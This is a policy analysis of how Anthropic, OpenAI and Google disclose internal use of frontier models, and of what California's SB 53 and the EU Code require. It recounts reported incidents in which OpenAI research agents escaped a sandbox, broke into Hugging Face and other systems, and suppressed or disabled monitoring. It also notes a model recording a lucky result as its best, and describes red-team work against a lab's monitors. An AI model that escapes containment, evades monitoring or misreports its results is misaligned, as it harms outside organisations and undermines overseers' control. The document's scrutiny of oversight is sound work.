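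Anthropic removed some text from its Alignment Risk Update on Mythos Preview because it might assist misuse or reveal commercially sensitive information. The company made the full text available to an internal Stress-Testing Team and to technical staff more broadly, and promised to give some outside reviewers access. Anthropic asks all these reviewers whether the redactions are appropriate, which gives the company a reason not to hide embarrassing passages.

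OpenAI has published its Raising Concerns Policy for employees and described the teams that handle oversight and security incidents. On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* set out early guidelines for safety cases, which are structured safety documents. OpenAI thinks these should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. In reinforcement learning, a model learns from rewards for its actions. OpenAI called full safety cases "an aspirational north star", so the guidelines describe a goal more than its current practice.

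OpenAI did not name anyone who approves internal use in the Frontier Governance Framework it published in May. In November, it disclosed that a model must pass a review before it moves from research to staff use, and again before release. The new requirement at least creates a definite point at which the company must decide whether a model can proceed. If OpenAI reported the result of each review, outsiders could also see how often models failed.

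### How the disclosures compare

| Category | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | Detailed results for Mythos Preview and comparisons with public models | Particular abilities of unreleased models, in mathematics and cybersecurity | Effect of Gemini 4 Argon on the pace of AI research |
| Usage | Types of work, autonomy, productivity and examples of failure | Codex's part in training; limited staff use of a long-running model | Automation of some AI research, with people still involved |
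| Safety mitigations | Review before wide internal use, monitoring and known errors | Monitoring of coding agents, changes after a pause, and containment during research | AI control and an alignment assessment |
| Governance | Who judges risk and who sees redacted text | Review before staff use, incident teams and a policy for raising concerns | General commitments in its framework |

All three companies have covered capabilities, usage and safety mitigations to some extent, but an entry in the table may represent anything from one sentence to fifty pages. Anthropic's account of Mythos Preview is the most detailed for a single model. OpenAI has published more often and revealed more about changes to its procedures, but the information is spread across posts about different models. Google published its account with a public release, so it includes less about models that remained inside the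 company.

Meta has disclosed that a model reached a real organisation's systems during an evaluation, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*. In its first framework, xAI listed internal use among the subjects it might publish information about, but did not commit to doing so.

### How long the public waited

Anthropic's staff began using Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026, and the company published the model's system card and risk update 42 days later, on 7 April. This is the clearest documented interval between internal use and public disclosure. If Anthropic used SB 53's default schedule and counted from 1 January, OES could have received a first summary on 1 April, six days before the public disclosure.

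Charnock and colleagues propose a report every 90 days or after any significant change in internal use, whichever comes first. Giving staff a model that worried Anthropic enough to require a new kind of review was surely a significant change, so under their proposal a report would have been due much sooner, even though the six-week interval is well within the 90 days.

Anthropic had an earlier opportunity to disclose Mythos Preview in its first Risk Report, published in February. The report discusses the monitoring of internal use, but the most capable model it covers is Opus 4.6. The company's voluntary policy extends these reports to internal models that may pose risks beyond those of its public models. Anthropic may have finished the report before it concluded that Mythos Preview was such a model. Even so, people who read the report in late February to learn the company's current level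 of risk got an assessment that omitted its most capable model.

The policy also requires a public discussion when Anthropic releases a model significantly more capable than those in its last Risk Report. The online essay *Anthropic did not publish a "risk discussion" of Mythos* contends that the company missed this deadline. On 7 April, Anthropic announced that many of its partners had already been using Mythos "for several weeks". The company could reply that early access for selected partners wasn't a release, and that the release came when it gave access to more than 40 additional organisations. The essay treats this distinction as unprincipled. The objection has some force, since Anthropic treated the April announcement as an occasion to publish even though it never made the model generally available.

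For OpenAI's long-running model, the interval is unknown because OpenAI's July post doesn't give the date staff first used the model. For about two months between the announcement of the geometry result and the account of the model's misbehaviour, the public knew about its mathematical ability but not about the pause. OpenAI published the account several weeks after it began restoring access, when it could also describe the new safeguards.

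The available dates for Gemini 4 Argon don't show how long Google's staff had been using the model. Kavukcuoglu (2026) announced it for Google in *Gemini 4 Argon* on 30 September. Google opened it to everyone on 13 October, according to a second post, also titled *Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026). *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) described Google's approach to safety and security for the model that same day, 13 days after the announcement.

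### What the law required

California law probably required Anthropic to publish part of the Mythos Preview system card. Anthropic's partners were using the model to find flaws in their own software, which looks more like ordinary use than evaluation, so giving them access probably counted as deployment. If so, Anthropic had to publish a transparency report, including summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments. If the partners' earlier access also counted as deployment, that report was due several weeks before 7 April.

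SB 53 did not require Anthropic to publish the date internal use began, the staff survey or the examples of poor work. Anthropic wrote the Alignment Risk Update under its voluntary policy. The two documents gave the public much more information about internal use than a minimal transparency report would have.

OpenAI published its July post voluntarily. Only staff could use the model, so SB 53 didn't require a transparency report, and OpenAI could have kept the pause from the public. SB 53 also didn't require OpenAI to give the November account in the form it chose.

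Google had to publish a transparency report because it released Gemini 4 Argon. Its assessments of cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control overlap with SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk. Faster AI research does not by itself meet that definition, so Google probably had more freedom to leave out its findings about it.

SB 53's ban on false or misleading statements also covers statements that companies publish voluntarily. A company that exaggerated in a blog post how much internal use it monitors could face a penalty, while one that published nothing on the subject would avoid that risk. The ban protects readers from false reassurance, but it also gives cautious lawyers a reason to cut voluntary posts.

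### Outside reviews

A penalty for false statements helps only if someone can check the statements. Charnock and colleagues admit that a developer could understate the risks of internal use, but think it has little incentive to do so because its published framework creates a record. This seems too optimistic, since a record of a company's promises doesn't show what its models did. Reviewers with access to internal evidence are better able to find errors.

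Anthropic has published risk reports that METR then reviewed. The first review, in 2025, covered a pilot report on the risk of sabotage by Anthropic's models. Anthropic shared existing internal material with METR for that review and answered written and spoken questions. On 8 May 2026, METR published a review of the section on automated research in Anthropic's February Risk Report. Mythos Preview had been public knowledge for a month by then, so METR's review of the company's regular report lagged behind its models.

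METR staff member David Rein also spent three weeks trying to defeat part of Anthropic's systems for monitoring internal agents and found several new vulnerabilities. This was a more demanding check than reviewing a document, because Anthropic could not have described weaknesses it didn't know about.

On 10 April, three days after publishing the Alignment Risk Update, Anthropic corrected its account of an attempt to defeat the monitoring used during training. The testers had examined one key component, not the full system. Few outside readers could have noticed the error without access to the test.

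In May 2026, METR published the first assessment of internal use across several companies, a study of internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It covered February and March, when Anthropic's staff began using Mythos Preview. xAI was not included. The four companies took part voluntarily and could decline next time, because SB 53 doesn't require outside evaluation.

Google also uses outside testers before release. Its report on Gemini 4 Argon has a general section on their work and separate sections on their testing for weapons, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. The report's assessments of AI research and overall loss of control, which are the most relevant to internal use, have no such section, although the general section may partly cover these areas. Testers who receive a model shortly before release can measure what it can do, but they would need the company's logs and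 access to its staff to judge how it has been used.

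## What do regulators hold that the public cannot see?

Two government offices should by now hold some of the evidence that outside reviewers lack. OES should have the internal-use summaries, and the AI Office should have the Model Reports. The public has no right to read either in full.

Neither California's OES nor any developer appears to have disclosed how many internal-use summaries OES has received, if any, which companies sent them, or what reporting schedules they chose. No summary seems to have leaked or been released through a records request, so the public doesn't know what any summaries contain.

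### How developers file in California

Developers send Cal OES periodic summaries of their internal-use assessments through an online portal. The agency's page about the law, *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, links to the portal and lists one other kind of submission, reports of critical safety incidents, which members of the public can also make.

The page's instructions for the summaries only quote the sentence in SB 53 that creates the duty. The page has no list of topics, minimum length or sample answer, although it calls for "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting". The linked form may require more. If OES published a blank copy, outsiders could at least see which questions developers have to answer.

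The portal belongs to the California Cybersecurity Integration Center, part of OES. Jonathan Snow, the OES deputy director responsible for it, told legislators in August 2026 that the center's mission is to protect the state's economy, critical infrastructure and computer networks from cyber incidents, according to CalMatters' transcript of the hearing. Staff with that background should be able to judge a developer's account of how it protects model weights. Deciding whether a model deliberately underperformed in a safety test takes different expertise. OES has at least some of it, because Michael Chen, who co-wrote the Carnegie Endowment report *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) on implementing SB 53, now works there.

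According to that report, the law relies on companies to disclose their evidence but gives government bodies the power to verify it. Nearly all verification of internal-use summaries is left to OES, because no one else routinely receives them.

### Has anyone filed?

Rebecca Bauer-Kahan chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, which oversees SB 53. At the August hearing, more than seven months after the law took effect, she said, "It's unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53," according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. She had just been discussing the law's thresholds, so she may have been thinking of incident reports more than summaries.

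Her doubt isn't evidence that companies broke the law. A developer on the default schedule would have reached its third due date on 1 October, but one that chose a yearly schedule might have sent nothing so far and still be complying. The public couldn't distinguish a year in which five companies each filed three summaries from one in which nobody filed any.

### Who can see a summary after it arrives?

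SB 53 limits access to the summaries to personnel with a specific need to know and exempts them from the California Public Records Act. Section 22757.13, which Counsel Stack reproduces, treats the summaries more strictly than other confidential reports in one important way.

| Document | Exempt from public records requests? | Does SB 53 expressly allow OES or the Attorney General to send it to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or other state agencies? | Part of the annual OES report? |
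|---|---|---|---|
| Internal-use summary | Yes | No | No |
| Critical safety incident report | Yes | Yes | Yes, in anonymised and combined form, after OES has reviewed it |
| Report from an employee covered by SB 53's whistleblower rules | Yes | Yes | No |

OES and the Attorney General must "strongly consider" trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security before they share an incident report or an employee's report. The statute permits them to share incident reports with legislators and the Governor but does not require it, although CalMatters (2025) wrote that the reports "will be shared."

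The law does not expressly allow OES to send the summaries to the Governor and the Legislature. Suppose Northmere, the invented developer from the earlier timeline, tells OES in its April summary that its monitoring misses a third of the test cases in which a model tries to hide what it is doing. In May a model deceives the monitoring, and Northmere reports the incident. OES may send the Governor and the Legislature the May report, but it has no express authority to send them the April summary, which might have helped them prevent the incident.

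The "personnel" with a need to know probably include only OES staff, because the Legislature left the summaries off its list of documents that OES may pass on. The clause does not limit the word to OES staff, however, so one could argue that it also covers a Governor's adviser or an investigator in the Attorney General's office. Even if it covers only OES staff, an investigator could demand a copy from the developer.

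OES can also use what it learns without handing over documents. For example, the state's Government Operations Agency consulted OES on a November report that recommended wider incident reporting and more transparency about automated AI research, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). It is not clear whether OES drew on any summaries for its advice.

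#### What a records request might still obtain

The exemption covers the reports. It does not mention the letter in which a developer tells OES it will use a different schedule, or a log of when summaries arrived. A requester could reasonably ask for both, along with the blank form and any OES procedures for reading submissions.

OES might still refuse. The Public Records Act has a general exemption for records when the public interest in withholding them clearly outweighs the public interest in disclosure, and OES could argue that a filing date reveals when a company assessed a secret model. That argument would be weaker for a total count. Disclosing that OES received, say, nine summaries in 2026 would reveal no trade secrets and would answer Bauer-Kahan's question.

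#### Redactions in published documents

The redaction rules for frameworks also apply to transparency reports. A developer must keep the unredacted text but doesn't have to send it to OES. If a company redacts the paragraph of its framework on internal use, state officials won't see it either unless they ask for the text.

The AI Office receives frameworks without redactions. OpenAI's public framework only summarises the document that the Code requires, so the AI Office should have a fuller account of OpenAI's procedures than OES does.

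### What will the 2027 report cover?

From 1 January 2027, OES must send the Legislature and the Governor a yearly report. The report has to cover only the critical safety incidents OES has reviewed since the previous one. It does not include internal-use summaries, even in combined form, and OES does not have to state how many it received.

Each incident report states whether the incident was associated with internal use, so OES could still disclose in the report that, for example, two of five incidents involved internal models. The statute does not require that breakdown.

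OES will find it difficult to keep developers anonymous because there are so few of them. If it reported that a model had deceived its developer's monitoring in May, many readers could guess the company. OES must also leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, a developer's cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It may well decide that it is safest to publish only the number of incidents and a few general categories.

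The first report may also omit the year's best-known incident, the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models. Snow told legislators that it "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, according to Mission Local. OES would not have to include an incident that OpenAI was not required to report.

SB 53 doesn't require OES to publish the annual report, but the public-records exemption doesn't cover it, so anyone should be able to request a copy. The California Department of Technology has a separate report due on the same date, about the law's definitions. That report could change which companies must send summaries in future, but it doesn't record what they have sent. The department reserved the right to make public every comment it received on the definitions, with the commenter's name.

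### What does the AI Office receive in full?

Signatories may withhold parts of a Model Report from the AI Office only where national security laws require it. For example, a US company that tested a model against classified information about nuclear weapons might have to leave out those results, but it could not leave out results to protect its reputation.

Besides the description of internal use, the report contains evidence that outsiders rarely see. The Code's text, as the Future of Life Institute reproduces it, requires:

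- all test results that matter for understanding the model's systemic risks, with at least five randomly chosen examples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test;
- an estimate of how dangerous the model would be with its abilities fully drawn out, compared with the risk when safeguards are in place;
- the known limits of each safeguard, and the measures that protect the weights;
- available reports from outside evaluators and security reviewers, as far as confidentiality agreements allow.

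The random examples are especially useful because the developer cannot pick flattering ones, and the AI Office can ask for more. When Claude Mythos Preview recorded a lucky measurement as its best result in the coding task, the score alone would have looked good, but an official who read the full record could have seen the 160 repeated experiments behind it.

The framework that signatories send to the AI Office must also contain forecasts. For each systemic risk with defined tiers, the company estimates when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has reached, and explains its assumptions. A government that wanted early notice of a much more dangerous model would find these forecasts more useful than most of what companies publish.

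Other material stays with the company until the AI Office asks for it. Signatories must keep a detailed description of the model's architecture, its tests and its safeguards for at least 10 years after release. They must also record the key decisions in their risk management. The AI Office would request the record of those decisions if it wanted to know why a company let its engineers use a model before testing had finished.

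As in California, the public can't check how much of this the Commission has received. It lists the companies that signed the Code, but it does not appear to have published a list of the Model Reports it has received.

#### What must signatories publish?

Signatories to the Code must publish summaries of their frameworks and Model Reports only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risks. They can remove anything that would weaken their safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. They do not have to publish a summary for a model at least as safe as a reference model the Code accepts.

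The Code does not specify who decides whether publication is necessary, so in practice the developer decides first. For a model that only staff use, the developer might argue that customers face no direct risk and would gain nothing from a summary. A critic could reply that publication helps assess the risk because outside researchers can find mistakes in the developer's assessment. The AI Office could settle this by telling signatories what it expects.

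Even when a public summary of the Model Report is necessary, it can leave out internal use. The summary must describe the risk assessment's results and the safeguards at a high level, but the account of how the model has helped to develop, oversee or test other models is in a different part of the report. A company could therefore give that account to the AI Office without publishing any of it.

California gives the public a firmer right to information about released models, because a developer must publish a transparency report whether or not it thinks this is necessary.

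#### What binds EU officials?

The Code refers to Article 78 of the AI Act, which requires the Commission, national authorities and anyone else who helps apply the Act to respect the confidentiality of what they learn. In particular, it protects trade secrets, source code, security interests and the conduct of investigations. The Commission may share confidential information with regulators outside the EU that have signed confidentiality agreements. The experts who chaired the drafting of the Safety and Security chapter wanted the AI Office to play a larger part in international discussions because the companies' reports would give it "unique information".

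EU law has no equivalent of SB 53's blanket exemption for these reports. Under the EU's general rules on access to documents, a resident can ask the Commission for a Model Report, and the Commission must weigh the request. It can withhold the report to protect commercial interests or an investigation, unless there is an overriding public interest in disclosure. Most requests for a full report would probably fail, but the requester could argue for releasing part of it, which a requester in California cannot do for a summary.

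### How could more become public?

The simplest way for the public to see these filings would be for developers to publish them. SB 53's confidentiality clause binds OES and does not stop a company from posting its internal-use summary with the sensitive passages removed. Anthropic's voluntary risk reports already contain much of what one would expect in such a summary, though the public does not know how closely the two match.

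#### Insiders

An employee might know that a company's summary left something out. If SB 53's whistleblower rules cover that employee, the Attorney General may pass the employee's report to the Legislature. Legislators could therefore learn about a danger from the report, even though OES has no express authority to show them what the company's summary says about it.

*California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed who qualifies for protection. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's September 2025 analysis confirms that one amendment removed contractors from coverage. This could matter for internal use, because a contractor who tests an unreleased model may see as much as an employee does. "Illusion" seems too strong for the staff who are covered, since the law protects them when they go to the authorities.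 But they are a small group, and the law does not protect them when they give documents to a journalist.

In the EU, the chapter's chairs considered the existing legal protections limited and recommended a dedicated channel for AI whistleblowers to communicate anonymously. The Commission opened one in November 2025. The Code's examples of a healthy risk culture also include not retaliating, including when someone publishes information about systemic risks, but companies do not have to adopt every example.

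#### Outside evaluators

Under the Code, signatories must give some independent evaluators free access to their most capable released models. This includes the version with the fewest safeguards, where one exists, such as a helpful-only version that otherwise only staff might use. If evaluators follow the company's disclosure procedure, the company normally can't delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days. The evaluators could show the public what an employee could do with the least-safeguarded version, but they would learn little about what employees had done with it. The duty doesn't cover models that never reach the market.

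#### Courts, legislators and the press

A lawsuit could make a summary public. If the Attorney General sued a developer for misleading OES, the summary would be the main evidence. The public-records exemption doesn't automatically seal court papers, so the developer would have to persuade a judge to keep the text secret. Attorney General Rob Bonta has announced an investigation into OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face, but it may not lead to a lawsuit.

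Legislators can ask companies directly. On 27 October, the committee held a hearing on how SB 53 was working, listed as an *Outcomes Review Hearing of SB 53 (Wiener) Statutes of 2025*. The next day, *California lawmakers call for 'comprehensive' slate of AI safeguards and regulations* (Leathley, 2026) described lawmakers questioning AI company executives and experts. If asked, executives are free to say how many summaries their company has sent, and on what dates.

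Companies can also decline to cooperate. Members of Congress demanded key records from OpenAI after the Hugging Face incident, "to little avail," according to Mission Local. In early September, Reuters linked the company to a previously undisclosed May incident in which AI agents hijacked a German website.

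## Did the reporting duties catch the 2026 incidents with internal models?

No known incident with an internal model in 2026 became public through a report to OES or the AI Office. The public learned of the best-known one, the break-in at Hugging Face, from OpenAI's announcement. California officials concluded that OpenAI had not been required to report it, and in November the state sued the company under older laws.

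### What happened

In July 2026, OpenAI was evaluating internal research models when AI agents running on them got out of their test environment. Lecher (2026) reports in *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* that the agents compromised some of OpenAI's own systems and broke into Hugging Face, where developers share AI models and data. The attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents, according to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, which opened the state's lawsuit.

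OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control of the agents only when Hugging Face told it about the attack days later. It announced an "unprecedented cyber incident" on 21 July (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, Associated Press). Anthropic and Meta then disclosed that their own models had reached other organisations' systems during testing.

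More cases involving OpenAI emerged over the following months, including the hijacking of the German website in May. The California Attorney General also lists unauthorised access to databases of widely used code and to foreign government databases of health information. In a separate case, experimental agents gained administrator-level access to OpenAI's own critical systems. OpenAI told the Attorney General's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

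The victim, the company, journalists and state investigators each revealed some of this. No public disclosure shows that OES knew of any of it earlier.

### Why California did not require a report

Jonathan Snow, the OES deputy director, told legislators in August that the Hugging Face attack did not meet SB 53's threshold. Pho (2026) later reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that Scott Wiener, the law's author, considered the narrower law a mistake.

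An incident is reportable only if it meets the definition of a critical safety incident, which has four categories. The table applies each category to what is publicly known about the attack. It uses the law firm O'Melveny's summary of the categories and adds the statute's qualification to the last one.

| Category | The Hugging Face attack | Reportable on this ground? |
|---|---|---|
| Someone accesses, changes or steals model weights without permission, and death or bodily injury results | No reported theft of weights and no reported injury | No |
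| Harm results because a catastrophic risk has materialised | A cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, but no reported damage near $1 billion | Probably not |
| The developer loses control of a model, and death or bodily injury results | OpenAI lost control, but nobody was reported hurt | No |
| A model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk | The agents escaped unnoticed, but it is less clear that they deceived OpenAI | Possibly |

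Two of the categories apply only if someone is hurt, so they suit accidents with machines better than attacks on computers. Under the loss-of-control category, OpenAI would have had to report within 15 days if the agents had disrupted a hospital's systems and a patient had been injured as a result, but not if they had taken over a bank's servers for a week and injured nobody.

#### Did a catastrophic risk materialise?

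Whether the attack fits the second category is more debatable. Agents carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and evaded their developer's control, which matches part of the definition of catastrophic risk, but the attack fell short of the scale the definition requires.

In the ordinary meaning, a catastrophic risk materialises when the catastrophe happens. One could argue for a broader reading, in which the scale requirement applies to the risk and not to the harm. OpenAI would then have run a foreseeable risk of a very destructive cyberattack, the risk would have materialised in a milder form, and the harm to Hugging Face would have "resulted" from it. The state's later claim that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" would support part of this argument. But OES evidently didn't adopt the broader reading, which would also make almost any serious hack by an AI agent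 reportable and leave the injury requirements in the other categories with little effect.

#### Did the models deceive OpenAI?

Only the fourth category can apply before anyone suffers harm. It has several conditions, and on the public evidence, the only one the Hugging Face attack clearly meets is that the agents got around OpenAI's controls.

Agents that escape a sandbox by exploiting a weakness have defeated a control, but they have deceived their developer only if they also hid what they were doing, for example by falsifying a log. According to Boone, Attorney General Rob Bonta alleges in the lawsuit that OpenAI's models "conceal and attempt to deceive monitors about their misbehavior". The allegation is about OpenAI's models generally, so it doesn't establish what these agents did in July.

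The exception for tests would probably not excuse OpenAI from reporting. It covers only evaluations designed to provoke deception of the developer, and a test of hacking skill has a different purpose, even if deception occurs during it. The last condition, materially increased catastrophic risk, is harder to assess. OpenAI could say it fixed the weakness and the danger passed. A critic could reply that the attack showed what the models can do and tend to do, and that repairing the sandbox does not change either.

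A later disclosure fits this category better. In early October, OpenAI reported that internally deployed agents had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. The exception for tests would be harder to invoke here because the agents were in internal use. If an agent concealed its actions by suppressing an alert during ordinary work, the main remaining question would be how much this increased catastrophic risk. Snow's August statement could not have covered this disclosure, and the public can't tell whether OpenAI reported it to OES, because incident reports are confidential.

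#### Would a report have helped?

If the Hugging Face attack had been reportable and OpenAI discovered it by 21 July, the report would have been due by 5 August, and OpenAI had already told the public by then. SB 53 would also have required only a short description, whereas OpenAI has since published a detailed technical report and an independent one, according to Smalley (2026), in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*.

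A broader duty would have mattered more for the incidents that OpenAI had not announced. If the law had required a report of every loss of control that affected an outside organisation, OES could have learned about the German website in May or June, before the larger attack, and might have noticed a pattern. More than 80 short reports would have been a substantial burden for both OpenAI and OES, although some of the incidents may have stayed within OpenAI and so not required a report.

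Few people defend the gap. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in August, in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, that OpenAI itself wanted the state to strengthen SB 53. Ziosi wrote in November that California must ensure the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

### Does testing count as internal use?

Whether OpenAI had to report the attack does not depend on whether it was "using" its models internally, because the definition of a critical safety incident covers frontier models in any setting. Internal use would have affected only the field on the form for whether the incident was associated with internal use. The distinction matters much more for the internal-use summary, which covers only risk from internal use.

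OpenAI can reasonably argue that a test is part of development, because SB 53 lists development and use separately. OpenAI's account of its process also places research in sandboxes before "internal deployment". Bonta's complaint refers mostly to "testing" and "development", which suggests these are natural words for what happened.

The stronger argument is that testing counts as internal use. The Legislature's definition of "deploy" excludes access given mainly for developing or evaluating a model, but the Legislature made no such exclusion for internal use. A company that sets hundreds of agents to work on its own computers is also using the model in the everyday sense, even if its purpose is testing. And if testing did not count, a developer could omit from its summaries the period when a model has the fewest safeguards. According to the California Attorney General, OpenAI deliberately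 leaves out or removes the protections of its public models while it experiments with and trains new ones.

A court could still disagree, since no one appears to have litigated the phrase. It could also distinguish running a model to measure it from running it to get work done, though that distinction would be hard to apply to an agent tested on realistic work.

Either duty also applies only if the research model had passed the computing threshold, which is likely but not certain for an experimental version.

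### Should a summary have warned OES beforehand?

Under the default schedule, counted from 1 January, OpenAI's second internal-use summary was due on 1 July, within three weeks of the announcement about Hugging Face. That summary would have been the last routine chance to tell the state how well OpenAI contained its research models.

A sandbox escape by a model with strong hacking skills seems to belong in a summary, because SB 53 requires frameworks to address models that circumvent oversight. OpenAI says in its framework that it assesses internal models for this risk "in some cases". An experimental model with advanced cyber abilities and weakened safeguards ought to be one of those cases.

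Bonta's case strengthens this expectation. He alleges that OpenAI tested models "it knew to be dangerous". If that is true, somebody at OpenAI had assessed them, and the remaining questions are whether the assessment concerned catastrophic risk and whether the test was internal use. He also alleges that in the weeks before the attack OpenAI ignored or missed signs that agents had left the test environment and were misusing other organisations' resources. The legal consequences depend on whether OpenAI ignored the signs or missed them. If it noticed them and wrote them up, it could hardly have left them out of an honest summary about containment, but if it missed them, it would have had nothing to report and might have described the sandbox as secure in good faith.

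A system in which developers assess themselves can leave regulators without the details they need to judge a safeguard. Johnson (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, notes testimony to Congress by groups including METR that many developers rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor models under test, or restrain the models through prompts. An OES official who read that "monitoring covers all research runs" would need to know what did the monitoring and how often it failed, but SB 53 doesn't require a summary to include either.

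The confidentiality of the summaries prevents anyone outside from deciding between several very different accounts:

- OpenAI may have warned OES about weak containment, in which case the state had notice and took no visible action.
- OpenAI may have sent a summary that left out the research models because it classified the tests as development.
- OpenAI may have assured OES that its containment was sound. That could break SB 53's ban on misleading statements, unless OpenAI made the statement in good faith and it was reasonable.
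- OpenAI may have had nothing due in July, because it had chosen a longer schedule or made no new assessment.

On the default schedule, the next summary was due on 1 October, about ten weeks after the announcement. That summary should have included any assessment OpenAI made of the catastrophic risk revealed by the attack, but the public also can't check whether it did.

### Were the incidents reportable in the EU?

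The EU's Code of Practice is stricter than SB 53 about this kind of event. Signatories must send the AI Office an initial report of a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning that their model was involved, even if nobody was injured. A two-and-a-half-day break-in at a platform that many developers depend on would very probably qualify. If OpenAI knew of its model's involvement by 21 July, its report was due no later than 26 July, ten days before California's deadline would have been.

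It is unclear whether the EU rules covered the model. OpenAI could argue that it had not placed the research model on the EU market and that the Act exempts testing before that point. On METR's reading, the duty to report serious incidents would still apply if the research model came from the same pre-training run as a model on sale in the EU. The case for a report would also be much stronger if any model already available to European customers took part in the attack. The hijacked website was German, but the duty depends on the model's status rather than the victim's location.

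Anthropic has signed the Code, so the same analysis applies to its incidents. Meta hasn't signed, so its reporting duty would come from the Act itself, which requires developers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents without undue delay but doesn't set the Code's deadlines.

It is unknown whether any of the three companies filed a report. The AI Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information, but it could have done so even if they had filed short initial reports. The office had limited options for dealing with a missing report in July, because its power to impose fines began on 2 August. It can still ask OpenAI about later incidents and about any failure that continued after that date.

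### The Midas Project's allegation

On 14 September, the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, made a separate accusation about OpenAI's promises on released models. It alleged that OpenAI had violated the law at least three times in 2026 (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*).

The allegation rests on the rule that a large frontier developer must follow its own framework. In its Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI commits to assessing each new model and placing it in one of three tiers for each of four risks: cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. The Midas Project found no tiers in the system cards for the GPT-5.6 preview in June, GPT-5.6 in July or GPT-6 Astra in September.

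OpenAI replied that it was "confident" in its compliance. It said its Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach and the newer document explains how its practices align with regulatory requirements. It had published an assessment of GPT-6 Astra under the Preparedness Framework, and that assessment rated the model "Critical" for cybersecurity.

That answer works better for some risks than for others. Knowing that Astra reached the highest cyber level tells a reader at least as much as a tier would have. But the Preparedness Framework has no assessment for loss of control, as the Midas Project pointed out in a comment quoted by Forlini, and the Hugging Face attack made that risk the hardest to ignore. OpenAI could add that its framework calls most of the loss-of-control tiers exploratory, which makes the promise to assign them less definite.

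If OpenAI never assigned the tiers, it may have failed to follow its framework. If it assigned them privately, it may have followed the framework but left the summaries that SB 53 requires out of its transparency reports. That omission would not be a violation for harmful manipulation, which falls outside the law's definition of catastrophic risk. OpenAI could produce dated assessments to disprove the first claim, but they would also make the missing summaries harder to defend.

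If each of the three releases counted as one violation, OpenAI would owe no more than $3 million. Bonta does not appear to have brought a case under SB 53 over the missing tiers, and no court has ruled on them.

Even a successful case would reveal little about internal use, because the allegation concerns models that OpenAI released. A tier for GPT-5.6 would not necessarily have applied to the research model that escaped. Outsiders could make the allegation because OpenAI had published both the promise and the system cards, but they have no comparable way to check a promise about a model that the company never releases.

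### The investigation and the subpoenas

Bonta opened an investigation into the Hugging Face attack in early September. Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), citing Politico, adds that he was one of the officials who cleared OpenAI's corporate restructuring a year earlier. As part of the restructuring agreement, OpenAI accepted binding security commitments, including an internal committee to review the safety and security of each model. This gives Bonta influence over OpenAI that he doesn't have over its competitors.

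Bonta referred to state laws on consumer protection, competition, data security, privacy and civil rights when he described his office's interest in the wider industry. Shopifreaks' account does not list SB 53 among them.

His office then subpoenaed OpenAI over a series of incidents involving its models (CBS News, *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*, 2026). SB 53 does not itself give the Attorney General subpoena power, so he probably relied on the general investigative powers of state departments. Those powers can cover much more than SB 53's reports do, including internal messages, test logs and the contents of any summary OpenAI had sent to OES.

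Bonta alleges that OpenAI refused to give detailed information about "the full universe of incidents known to the company". He says it answered the subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications that described selected incidents in general terms. Those communications may have been the notices OpenAI says it sent to affected organisations. OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the company had engaged "constructively" with the Attorney General's office and would continue to do so.

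If Bonta's account is right, it also shows that the state had learned little through SB 53's reporting channels. If the Attorney General could have read a full set of incident reports at OES, he would have had less need to ask OpenAI how many incidents there had been.

Other states have made similar demands. Pennsylvania joined a group of 15 seeking transparency from OpenAI about the breach, according to its attorney general's announcement, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. The announcement says OpenAI "released" the experimental model, though the company was still testing it internally.

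### The lawsuit

California Attorney General Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November. In *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), he accused the company of knowingly developing and testing advanced models without the safeguards and monitoring needed to protect the public, and of misleading people about it.

#### Does it rely on SB 53?

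The state's complaint cites two laws as grounds for the suit: the Unfair Competition Law, which bans unfair, unlawful and fraudulent business practices, and a section of the Civil Code that allows public officials to act against a public nuisance. SB 53 is not one of the grounds, and the complaint's long introduction does not mention it. It could still come in indirectly, because a plaintiff can use the violation of another statute to show that a business practice was "unlawful" under the Unfair Competition Law.

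Bonta's allegations overlap with SB 53 in two places. He alleges that OpenAI failed to follow its own internal policies, which SB 53 makes illegal if the policy is the company's framework. OpenAI's framework says that it runs models in sandboxes with restricted outside access by default. The attack alone doesn't prove this statement false, because the agents escaped from a sandbox that was in place but failed.

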